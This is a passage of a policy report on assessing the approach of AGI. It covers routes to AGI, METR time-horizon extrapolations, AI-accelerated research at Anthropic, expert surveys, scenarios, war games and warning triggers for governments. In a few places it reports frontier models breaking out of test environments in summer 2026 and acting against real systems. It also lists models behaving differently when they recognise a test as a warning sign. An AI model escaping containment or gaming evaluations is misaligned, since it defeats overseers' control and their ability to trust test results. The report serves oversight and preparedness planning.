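That last step has the weakest support. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check an answer. Progress on another test, WeirdML V2, had not sped up in the same way, though Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

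Developers often train world models on video. An AI system could use such a model's predictions to test a plan before acting. In 2025 Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported in *Nature* that their system DreamerV3 had learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without copying human players. It practised on its own predictions of what would happen in the game. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from the same year, learned from more than a million hours of video. After further training on only 62 hours of robot data, it could plan simple pick-and-place movements in unfamiliar laboratories.

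Both results are impressive, but Minecraft has fixed rules and moving a cup takes seconds. There is little evidence that the same methods can predict the effects of a new law or a company merger. World models may well matter sooner for training other AI systems, because developers can use them to generate practice environments.

An agentic algorithm runs a model in a loop. The model chooses a step, uses a tool such as a search engine, examines the result and chooses again. Developers can also give it a place to store notes, or let it divide a job among several copies of itself. Supporters of this route to AGI think current models already have much of the necessary knowledge and that better loops will let them use it to complete tasks.

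OpenAI has published some of the best evidence on agents in real use. In October 2026, its coding agents worked without human help to complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. The agents evidently help much more with some jobs than others, and a general system would have to close those gaps.

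### Brains, bodies and chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells, which signal only when something changes and store information where they process it. One argument for them is that a human brain uses only about 20 watts, so hardware that worked more like one might make constant learning, an ability current systems lack, practical. Intel's Hala Point, a research machine from 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws up to 2,600 watts. That is just over 1% as many neurons as the brain's 86 billion, and artificial neurons are much simpler than real ones. No developer has announced a frontier model trained on such a machine.

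Researchers in China pursue the brain-inspired route in both hardware and software. In 2025, Zhejiang University announced a machine with more than two billion artificial neurons, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain, a family of language models whose artificial neurons send brief signals, or spikes. One of these models began to answer very long inputs more than 100 times faster than a conventional model. This suggests that brain-inspired methods can make language models more efficient, but it is weaker evidence that they can replace them, because the developers adapted the model from an existing Alibaba language model.

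Cognitive scientists draw a different lesson from the brain, that learning can take relatively little data. A child learns a language from fewer than about 100 million words, whereas the largest training sets of 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. A developer who knew how children do this might need far less data and could train models for fields with few written records. Progress has been modest. In the first BabyLM competition, in 2023, teams trained models on no more than 100 million words. Most entries that imitated the order in which children learn gained little from it, and the best results came from changes to the network's design.

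Supporters of embodied AI think a system must act in the physical world to understand cause and effect. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, has long criticised the reliance on huge data sets and favours systems that learn many tasks from little data. In 2024 his institute presented Tong Tong, a simulated child that moves around a virtual home and sets itself tasks, such as wiping up spilt milk. The Chinese government named embodied AI among its industries of the future in March 2025.

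Foreign analysts should be careful about treating that as evidence of an AGI programme. Capable robots would be useful in factories and care homes even if they never contributed to AGI, so heavy spending on them fits China's emphasis on applications equally well. Better evidence would be a finding that training a model on robot data improved its performance on non-physical tasks.

New chip designs mostly speed up the other routes. Cerebras, an American company, makes a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer with 44 gigabytes of memory on it, so a model's weights travel a much shorter distance and answers arrive faster. Storing a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would still take 23 of these chips. Faster answers would let agents make more attempts in the same time, but would not by themselves give a model new abilities.

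| Route | How it might lead to AGI | Evidence by late 2026 | Early sign to watch | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling with checkable tasks | Skills from marked practice carry over to unmarked work | Fast gains in coding and mathematics, weaker open-ended work | Open-ended results improve without special training | Two more generations improve only on checkable tasks |
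| World models | Accurate predictions allow planning in unfamiliar settings | Success in a game and in short robot tasks | One model plans well in several unrelated settings | More data fails to extend predictions beyond a few minutes |
| Agentic algorithms | Tools, notes and teamwork turn knowledge into finished work | 46% success on two-to-four-hour research tasks at OpenAI | Success on day-long jobs with vague instructions | Better loops add nothing unless the model itself improves |
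| Neuromorphic computing | Low-power hardware makes constant learning affordable | Machines with one to two billion artificial neurons | A competitive model trained on such hardware | Ordinary chips use no more energy for the same work |
| Brain-inspired models | Brain-like signals allow long memory at low cost | Much faster handling of long inputs | An ability that conventional models of the same size lack | The advantage disappears in larger models |
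| Cognitive science | Human learning methods cut the data a model needs | Small gains in competitions | Equal performance from a thousandth of the data | Borrowed methods stop helping as models grow |
| Embodied AI | Physical action teaches cause and effect | Capable robots with limited ranges of tasks | Robot training improves non-physical reasoning | Models without bodies learn physical reasoning equally well |
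| New chip designs | Cheaper computing speeds up the other routes | Faster answers from existing models | A large fall in the cost of a completed task | Cheaper computing leaves open-ended work no better |
| Automated AI research | AI speeds up the research that produces better AI | Progress at Anthropic about twice as fast as before | The pace rises again without faster growth in compute | AI does more of the research but the pace levels off |

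The evidence is strongest for three pathways: scaling, agents and automated research. They also reinforce one another, because a better model makes a better agent, which can do more of the research for the next model. An assessor with little time should study these three first and assign a small team to monitor the rest.

### Extrapolating time horizons

Officials often ask when AI will be able to do a month's work unaided. The usual estimate is based on a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

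*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. The team, at METR, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and gave AI models the same tasks. They then fitted a curve to show how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. They found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. By November 2026 the doubling time was about 3.6 months and the best public models had reached a horizon of 27 hours, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

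The time until models reach a longer horizon is

months needed = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

A working month is about 167 hours, 6.2 times 27 hours, or 2.63 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the increase would take about nine and a half months, until early September 2027. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, it would take about 18 months, until around the start of June 2028. A working year of 2,000 hours would follow in autumn 2028 at the faster rate and in summer 2030 at the slower one.

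The starting figure is uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-analysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, which would shift the faster forecast by about a month. But if the human times were all too high or too low by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

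| Present horizon | Months to reach 167 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | Months to reach 167 hours, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 14 | 27 |
| 27 hours | 9.5 | 18 |
| 62 hours | 5 | 10 |

Long tasks make these errors more likely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), Cotra, who works at METR, explained that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, which should help.

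Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that took two minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may explain part of the early growth in horizons. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose almost regularly with task length, so the finding is less of a reason to doubt the present trend.

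### What the extrapolation leaves out

A horizon of 167 hours would mean that a model succeeded half the time on well-defined tasks of that length. It would not mean that an AI could replace an employee for a month, because an employee's month usually consists of many smaller jobs with unclear instructions, missing information and colleagues who change their minds, and often nobody can mark the result.

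METR has begun to test some of this work. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but choosing what to test and recognising a good argument both matter in research.

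OpenAI's agents succeeded on slightly less than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so their horizon on the company's own work was probably around three hours or less, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. He concluded that influential forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice.

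The comparison somewhat understates what the models can do. Researchers may give agents jobs that are impossible as described, and an agent that needs one brief correction has failed to work unaided but may still have saved the researcher most of a day. Naam's benchmark figures are also partly inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Even so, OpenAI's agents have improved quickly on real work. In March they completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and in October they completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. At these low success rates, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. Naam found much slower growth at 80% reliability, so progress may be much slower for users who can't tolerate frequent failures. A government should collect the same figures for its own work, at the level of reliability it needs.

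### The 2025 survey of researchers

Many AI researchers doubted that the main route would lead to AGI. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Progress since then has been faster than the trend at the time implied. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Doubling every seven months, it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026, but METR measured 27 hours. The tasks changed in between, so the comparison is rough, but an error in the tasks seems unlikely to explain a nearly fourfold difference.

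The respondents may still have been right. They were asked about AGI rather than software tasks, and the weak results on open-ended work are roughly what a sceptic would have expected. It is also unclear what respondents took "current approaches" to mean. The first reasoning models were only six months old when the survey appeared, and much of the later progress came from the kind of training used to build them. A respondent who was thinking only of larger models trained on more text could reasonably claim to have been right. The society would learn more from a new survey that asked separately about larger models, training on checkable tasks, and AI that does AI research.

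### Recursive improvement at Anthropic

Recursive improvement could speed up the other routes. AI writes code, runs experiments or suggests ideas, and researchers use the results to build a better model, which then helps more with the next one. People may stay in charge throughout. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's own system as a "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks, while people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

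In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and a share of tasks does not measure how important they were. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation in which Claude leads most of the research by the middle of 2027. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude already leads.

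The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying internal test scores, computing use and staffing, and they interviewed about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they did not ask to try the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

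Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. An official who wants to know how fast the whole industry is moving should not simply use Anthropic's figure.

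METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the causes add up, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. But other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest of them. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

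### The redacted evidence

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since a description of what speeds up research would help a rival speed up its own. The redactions also prevent the public from checking the evidence that matters most for predicting what comes next.

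METR disclosed some limits on its independence. It took no payment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also withdrew from a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities.

The difference between private and public information had already affected Anthropic's reports. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company put the speed-up from AI at less than 2x. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company added that a speed-up above 2x seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one of the company's indicators.

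Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate and can plausibly attribute this to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models.

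Staff surveys are a poor substitute for the missing evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, criticised a survey for its small sample and coarse questions, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

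The Steering Committee cannot demand the unredacted report, but Congress could, and Mowshowitz endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A closed briefing would be a reasonable first step, since it would let officials see the analysis of bottlenecks while protecting the company's methods.

### Why faster research need not run away

In a runaway, each improvement in AI would arrive sooner than the last, until progress was too fast for people to follow. Cotra warned that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A single doubling of speed does not show that the acceleration will compound, because a laboratory could keep making two years' progress every year without getting any faster.

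Part of the reason is that research includes steps AI may not speed up. Suppose AI makes half of a project 12 times faster, and the other half consists of waiting for training runs. The whole project becomes only

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12) = 1.85 times faster

If AI speeds up only half of the work, the whole can go at most twice as fast, even if that half takes no time. Employees could therefore be right that AI makes much of their own work 12 times faster while their company's models improve only twice as fast. Thomas Kwa of METR similarly argued that a large rise in the code each researcher produces need not speed up research as much, though some of his colleagues disagree with his model.

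Improvements may also get harder to find. A simple rule shows how much this matters:

time for the next generation = time for the last one × extra difficulty ÷ extra research speed

Suppose the first generation of AI takes 12 months to develop and each new one makes research 50% faster. If each generation also takes 20% more work than the last, the next three take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. All the generations together would take no more than five years, however many there were. This would be a runaway, at least until it hit a physical limit. If each generation instead takes 80% more work, the next three take 14.4, 17.3 and 20.7 months. Research is by then more than three times as fast as at the start, but progress has slowed.

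Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divided the loop into three stages and considered what METR's findings imply for each:

- **From better AI to more research labour.** He now thinks this stage is much stronger than he did, because a moderate gain in capability produced a large increase in useful work.
- **From labour to total research effort.** Progress doubled without running out of computing power for experiments, which counts against economists who thought a shortage would stop any such gain. It could still do so later.
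- **From effort to better AI.** Some recent progress came from new training methods that made improvements easier to find. He raised his estimate of this stage only slightly.

Davidson concluded that a runaway was more likely than he had thought but that it "could go either way". Mowshowitz is more worried, partly because METR saw no clear bottleneck ahead. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this finding covers only the next year. Anthropic also redacted the details behind it, so outsiders can't tell whether METR found good evidence that there was no bottleneck or merely found no evidence of one.

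Officials could test the two views by asking laboratories to report each quarter how fast they are progressing and how much computing power they used for experiments and training. A runaway would look more likely if the pace rose from twice the old rate to three times and then five times, without faster growth in computing power. If AI's share of the research rose from 25% to 75% while the pace stayed near twice the old rate, that would be strong evidence against a runaway. Davidson expects fully automated research to make progress two to three times faster even without a runaway, and he doubts that society could cope with that.

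## Turning findings into forecasts, scenarios and triggers

A minister who learns that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, or that memory chips will stay scarce through 2027, still does not know what to do.

Assessors have three main tools for turning such findings into decisions. Forecasters can estimate the probability that AGI will arrive by various dates. Planners can write scenarios, which describe a few different futures in enough detail to prepare for them. Officials can rehearse a crisis in an exercise to find out what they would be unable to do. Forecasts mostly help ministers decide when to act, while scenarios and exercises help them decide what to do.

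### Probability ranges over dates

A single date is a poor basis for planning because it hides how unsure the forecaster is. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked American national security specialists for the years by which AGI had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of arriving. The median answer was 2032 for a 50% chance and 2040 for a 90% chance. A minister who heard only "2032" might put off every decision until 2030, although these respondents thought AGI could well arrive sooner.

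The share of people who expect an event is easy to confuse with the event's probability. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also report that 80% of respondents expected AGI by 2035. This means that 80% named 2035 or an earlier year as their best guess, and each respondent thought AGI had only an even chance of arriving by the year they named.

The survey described AGI as having human-level knowledge and intelligence "in all domains", which is stricter than Senator Rounds's "most cognitive tasks". Respondents would probably have predicted earlier dates under his definition.

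### What officials expect about losing control

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues carried out the survey for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. They sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Most respondents (87%) were serving or had served in the U.S. government, typically with ten years' experience.

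Survey respondents gave a median probability of 33% that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. With so much disagreement, a minister should see the whole range. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release about the survey, misreports the result as 33% of respondents expecting a loss of control.

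It is also unclear what respondents thought losing control would involve. About 60% of them gave AI less than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people by 2050. Either many of them imagined losing control of AI without mass deaths, or their answers were inconsistent. A planner would need to ask separately about an AI system that escapes for a day and one that nobody can ever stop.

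The sample was not representative. The team found people through professional networks and asked them to suggest others, which probably attracted those already worried about AI. The most striking finding, that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept, counts only the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions. The 61% amounts to 34 people, less than a third of the full sample. However, the survey closed before the public learned of most of the summer's incidents in which frontier models broke out of their test environments and acted against real systems, so the same people might give higher figures today.

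The respondents' answers about government are more useful than their guesses about AI, because they would have had to run any process for turning a warning sign into a decision. In their written comments, they described the lack of such a process. They split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would precede AGI, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical.

A larger survey, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (July 2026), found a similar pattern. Foreign policy experts disagreed about almost everything to do with AI in 2035, but nearly all thought governments were failing to keep pace.

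### Scenarios in Ottawa and at RAND

On 26 March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a day-long workshop with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe how the organisers built the scenarios from three uncertainties: how capable AI becomes by 2030 (five possibilities), whether people can control it (two), and how many developers are at the frontier (three). That makes 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, from which they chose five:

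- **AI Stall:** AI barely improves, but people adopt it widely.
- **Precarious Precipice:** AI outperforms people at many tasks and seems one discovery away from AGI.
- **Hypercompetition:** two or more companies or states control superintelligent systems.
- **Hyperpower:** only one does.
- **Rogue ASI:** nobody can control a superintelligent system.

Three of the five involve superintelligence because the organisers chose extreme cases that governments had neglected, not because they gave it a 60% chance. They included controllable superintelligence, which they thought highly unlikely, because some companies and policymakers hope to achieve it.

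The selection omits an important case for a government preparing for AGI, in which AI reaches roughly human level by 2030 and stays there for a while. Cass-Beggs and da Mota left it out because they expected superintelligence to follow almost at once. Davidson's view that a runaway "could go either way" suggests that this case deserves its own scenario. Officials might have to spend several years governing AI workers about as able as people and dealing with the resulting disputes over jobs, liability and military use.

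Scenarios also go out of date. In the Precarious Precipice scenario, AI agents in 2030 complete well-defined tasks that would take an expert several hours or days. By METR's measure, the best public models could already complete such tasks half the time in November 2026. Planners should therefore check their scenarios against new test results at least twice a year.

RAND has written eight scenarios for the geopolitics of AGI. They vary in how centralised AGI development is and in the outcome: the United States gains power, its rivals gain power, the world order shifts in some other way, or development halts. RAND's researchers chose these scenarios for the size of their effects, even though they might be unlikely. Centralisation is a useful variable because a government can observe it, for instance by counting the developers within six months of the frontier, and can influence it through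 competition law and access to chips.

Scenarios become more useful for decisions when forecasters attach probabilities to them. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey in which forecasters estimated the chance of various harms under specific scenarios for AI progress. The next step is to multiply and add. Suppose forecasters give slow progress a 50% chance, moderate progress 35% and fast progress 15%, and put the chance of a serious attack at 1%, 4% and 20% respectively. The overall chance is

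0.50 × 1% + 0.35 × 4% + 0.15 × 20% = 4.9%

Fast progress is the least likely scenario, but it accounts for about three-fifths of the overall risk. If new evidence doubled its probability to 30%, with slow progress at 40% and moderate at 30%, the overall risk would rise to 7.6%. Officials can use this calculation to decide which evidence to look for, though the inputs are people's guesses.

### Playing out a crisis

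In RAND's "Day After" exercises, participants play senior officials at a National Security Council meeting. RAND used the method for information warfare, as its *Strategic Information Warfare* recounts, long before applying it to AGI. RAND's Girven reported 52 two-hour runs of nine AGI scenarios in about a year. They totaled more than 1,400 player hours, which implies 13 or 14 people per run.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots". It begins with American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. The players discuss what this means and consider options from their staffs. They then learn that a leading American company has crossed a performance threshold that it says represents AGI, and wants direct government support. They must recommend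 a course of action to the president.

The players soon had to judge two technical claims, that China could achieve AGI in 12 months and that the American company had already achieved it. A government that had settled on a definition of AGI and tests for it in advance could at least have started checking the company's claim that afternoon.

They also argued about bottlenecks. Many favoured more capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving laboratories sensitive or even classified data. Neither money nor power stations would have quickly relieved the shortage of high-bandwidth memory that was developing in the second half of 2025. An up-to-date list of bottlenecks might have changed their advice.

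Players disagreed most deeply over what the first country to build AGI would gain. Those who expected a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action, even if it made a crisis with China less stable and bypassed the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about AI safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing. Predd and colleagues report that players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether such an advantage would last. Without such an assessment, players based their recommendations on the beliefs they already held.

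RAND has since run other scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of a scenario in which a pandemic follows the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The 119 participants included senior government officials.

An exercise is a good way to find out what authority and information a government lacks. For example, a player might order an AI company to shut down a model, only for nobody to be able to name the law that permits it. Organisers should record every such gap and send the list to someone who can fix it. Harrigan's amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives would have required exercises first, then response plans, then a list of the gaps that would stop the plans from working.

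Exercises cannot show how likely a crisis is. In all six runs of "Two Moonshots", China launched a $200 billion programme because RAND wrote it into the script, so more runs would be no better evidence that it will happen. Participants may also overestimate the danger because they have just spent two hours dealing with it.

The designers' assumptions can also affect what players learn. One lesson Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew from 43 games of "Intelligence Rising", an exercise about possible AI futures, was that AI races are destabilising. That may well be true, but a game whose rules reward speed will tend to produce races. The finding would be more convincing if a second team reached it using different rules.

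### Cost and lead time

Officials can combine a forecast with a simple rule for deciding when to start a measure. Suppose it costs 1 unit and would avoid a loss of 20:

break-even chance = cost ÷ loss avoided = 1 ÷ 20 = 5%

Once the chance that a country will have needed the measure reaches 5%, the expected loss from going without it is 0.05 × 20 = 1, which equals the measure's cost. The country should have the measure ready by then, so officials should start once the chance of needing it within its lead time, the time it takes to put in place, passes 5%.

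Suppose forecasters estimate a 2% chance that the country will have needed the measure by the end of 2027, a 5% chance by the end of 2028 and a 10% chance by the end of 2029.

| Lead time | Latest sensible start |
|---|---|
| None | End of 2028 |
| One year | End of 2027 |
| Two years | End of 2026 |
| Three years | End of 2025, already missed |

A two-year lead time moves the start from the end of 2028 to the end of 2026, when the danger still looks remote. This is politically awkward because the minister has to spend the money while critics can fairly say that nothing has happened. Preparation can shorten the lead time. If designs and permits cost a tenth of the total and save a year, the government can pay for them now and postpone the rest.

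The survey of officials shows how much a government's start date depends on its forecast. Suppose a government wants to be able to find and isolate an AI system that has escaped control, and the cost and loss are the same as before. If the median estimate of 33% over ten years represents a constant risk, the chance passes 5% after about 15 months, so the government should already have started any measure that takes longer than that to prepare. The cutoff is just over three years if the ten-year estimate is 15%, and between four and five months if it is 75%. Two officials from the middle half of the sample could therefore agree on the rule and still disagree about whether a two-year project was overdue.

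The rule also assumes that the measure prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the break-even chance doubles to 10%. The size of the loss is uncertain too, and an official who raises the estimate from 20 to 2,000 can justify almost any measure. The cost must include any harm the measure might do. A crash programme meant to win a race to AGI could cause that race, so its true cost may be many times its budget.

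Cass-Beggs and da Mota argued that governments should prepare even if AGI or superintelligence had only a 5% chance of arriving within five years. By this rule, a 5% chance is a good reason to take any measure that costs less than a twentieth of the loss it would prevent, but it does not justify every measure on their list.

### Choosing a trigger

When the chance of needing a measure is still below the break-even point, officials can wait for a trigger. They need to choose an observable sign, a threshold, an owner who must respond, and an action. The entries below are illustrative.

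| Sign | Threshold | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking by closed models | Takes over a specified hardened network, unaided, in half of 20 attempts | Head of the cyber security agency | Within three days, order hospitals and banks to begin emergency repairs |
| Pace of AI research | Three times the 2024–25 rate for two quarters, without faster growth in computing power | Science minister | Within a week, send cleared staff to the laboratory |
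| Rival's lag | Less than two months on the government's own tests | National security adviser | Within 30 days, review laboratory security and contact the rival government |
| Open-ended office work | Meets the ministry's standard on 40 of 50 past jobs | Employment minister | Within 60 days, take an income-support plan to cabinet |

The threshold must leave enough time to act. British testers found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. If hospitals need six months for repairs, a warning based on the best closed model could come two months too late. The agency should then choose an easier test that models will pass sooner. This is urgent because GPT-6.2 Astra has already taken over the AI Security Institute's hardest test network. Counting from the institute's report of 1 December 2026, a model that anyone can download might do the same between April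 and July 2027.

A trigger can be worth having even if it is usually wrong. If the response costs 1 and avoids a loss of 20, the trigger breaks even at 19 false alarms for every real one. Ministers would lose patience long before that many false alarms, so it helps to start with a cheap action and add more expensive ones as the evidence grows. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels that could guide this. At level 0, AI systems operate normally. At level 1, signs of losing control appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several research findings that point to the same danger.

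The incidents of summer 2026 would have been hard to classify because they began in tests, which suggests level 1, but the models acted against real systems, which looks more like level 2. Officials should decide in advance how to classify such cases, because a company with a product to sell will argue for the lower level.

### Measures to start now and measures to hold back

Cass-Beggs and da Mota divided possible measures into "no regrets" actions, which would help in most scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. Their no-regrets list includes stronger cyber defences, better detection of new diseases, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The forum that the Federation of American Scientists described also looked for no-regrets actions to address misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and loss of control.

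They recommended starting both kinds as soon as possible because AI might advance suddenly. But some of the bets conflict. The list for a stall includes removing regulatory obstacles to adoption, while the list for the Precarious Precipice includes international limits on it. Others, such as citizen defence brigades, are neither cheap nor easy to explain to the public.

A better approach is to split each bet, doing the cheap part that shortens the lead time first and leaving the expensive or provocative part for later.

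| Area | Start on any timeline | Hold for a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and power companies | Repair known weaknesses and practise working by hand | Disconnect critical systems from the internet |
| Model testing | Hire a permanent team | Put inspectors in the laboratories |
| Job losses | Design a payment system | Begin the payments |
| International limits | Negotiate definitions and methods of inspection | Bring the limits into force |
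| State AGI project | Study its cost, security and effect on rivals | Build it |

Most of the work to start now would be useful even if AGI never arrives. Criminals already use AI against hospitals, so protecting hospitals has immediate value, and a testing team would improve what the government buys. Governments should be most reluctant to start a state AGI project, because a government that starts one by mistake cannot easily convince its rivals that it has stopped.

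### How triggers fail

Benchmarks and compute thresholds often become outdated before the event they are meant to signal, so each trigger should have a review date and officials should keep a harder test ready. Officials also need to guard against models that behave differently when they recognise a test, which *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists as a warning sign.

The sign that a trigger depends on may appear only inside a company. A trigger based on the pace of a laboratory's research is useless unless the government has a right to see figures like those Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. In "Two Moonshots" the company came forward because it wanted help, but a company that expected inspectors might well keep quiet.

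Experts may also disagree about what to watch. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or on the best warning signs. Governments can watch several signs and require action when any two appear, which lowers the risk of relying on the wrong one.

The most common failure may be that a warning sign appears but nobody is required to act. Officials can always ask for more evidence, especially if the response is expensive and the president has just praised the company concerned. Governments can address this by making action the default. For example, a law could start the planned response after seven days unless the minister signs and publishes a reason for stopping it.

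A trigger's owner must also still exist when the sign appears. The Steering Committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027, so the committee should assign its triggers to permanent offices and ask Congress to give those offices the powers they would need.

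## The charge of speculation and how to test it

Every trigger and start date depends on a forecast about a technology that nobody has built, so critics can fairly ask whether the exercise is speculation. They mean different things by the word. Some think nobody understands intelligence well enough to predict when machines will have it. Others point to decades of failed predictions, the commercial interests behind much of the evidence, the neglect of harms that AI already causes, or how slowly societies change. An assessor may be able to answer some of these complaints better than others.

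### Forecasting without a theory

No accepted theory specifies how much computing or data general intelligence requires, so nobody can calculate the requirements for AGI as Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls did for the atomic bomb. In March 1940 they estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, years before anyone had separated that much. Their answer of about a kilogram was far too low, but it persuaded the British government that a bomb might be practical.

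The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People apply the term to chess programs, face matching, transcription and predicting protein shapes. The researchers who coined it in a 1955 grant proposal conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, and Bender considers the assumption behind that conjecture unfounded. Her history gives good reason to distrust any chart of "AI progress" that combines unrelated systems. Her argument applies less to frontier models, because a single model can now do many of these tasks.

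Some forecasters concede part of the objection. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecast when an AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. They had based this forecast on METR's time horizons, but acknowledge that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any does. Even a perfect extrapolation of the trend would therefore not give them a date.

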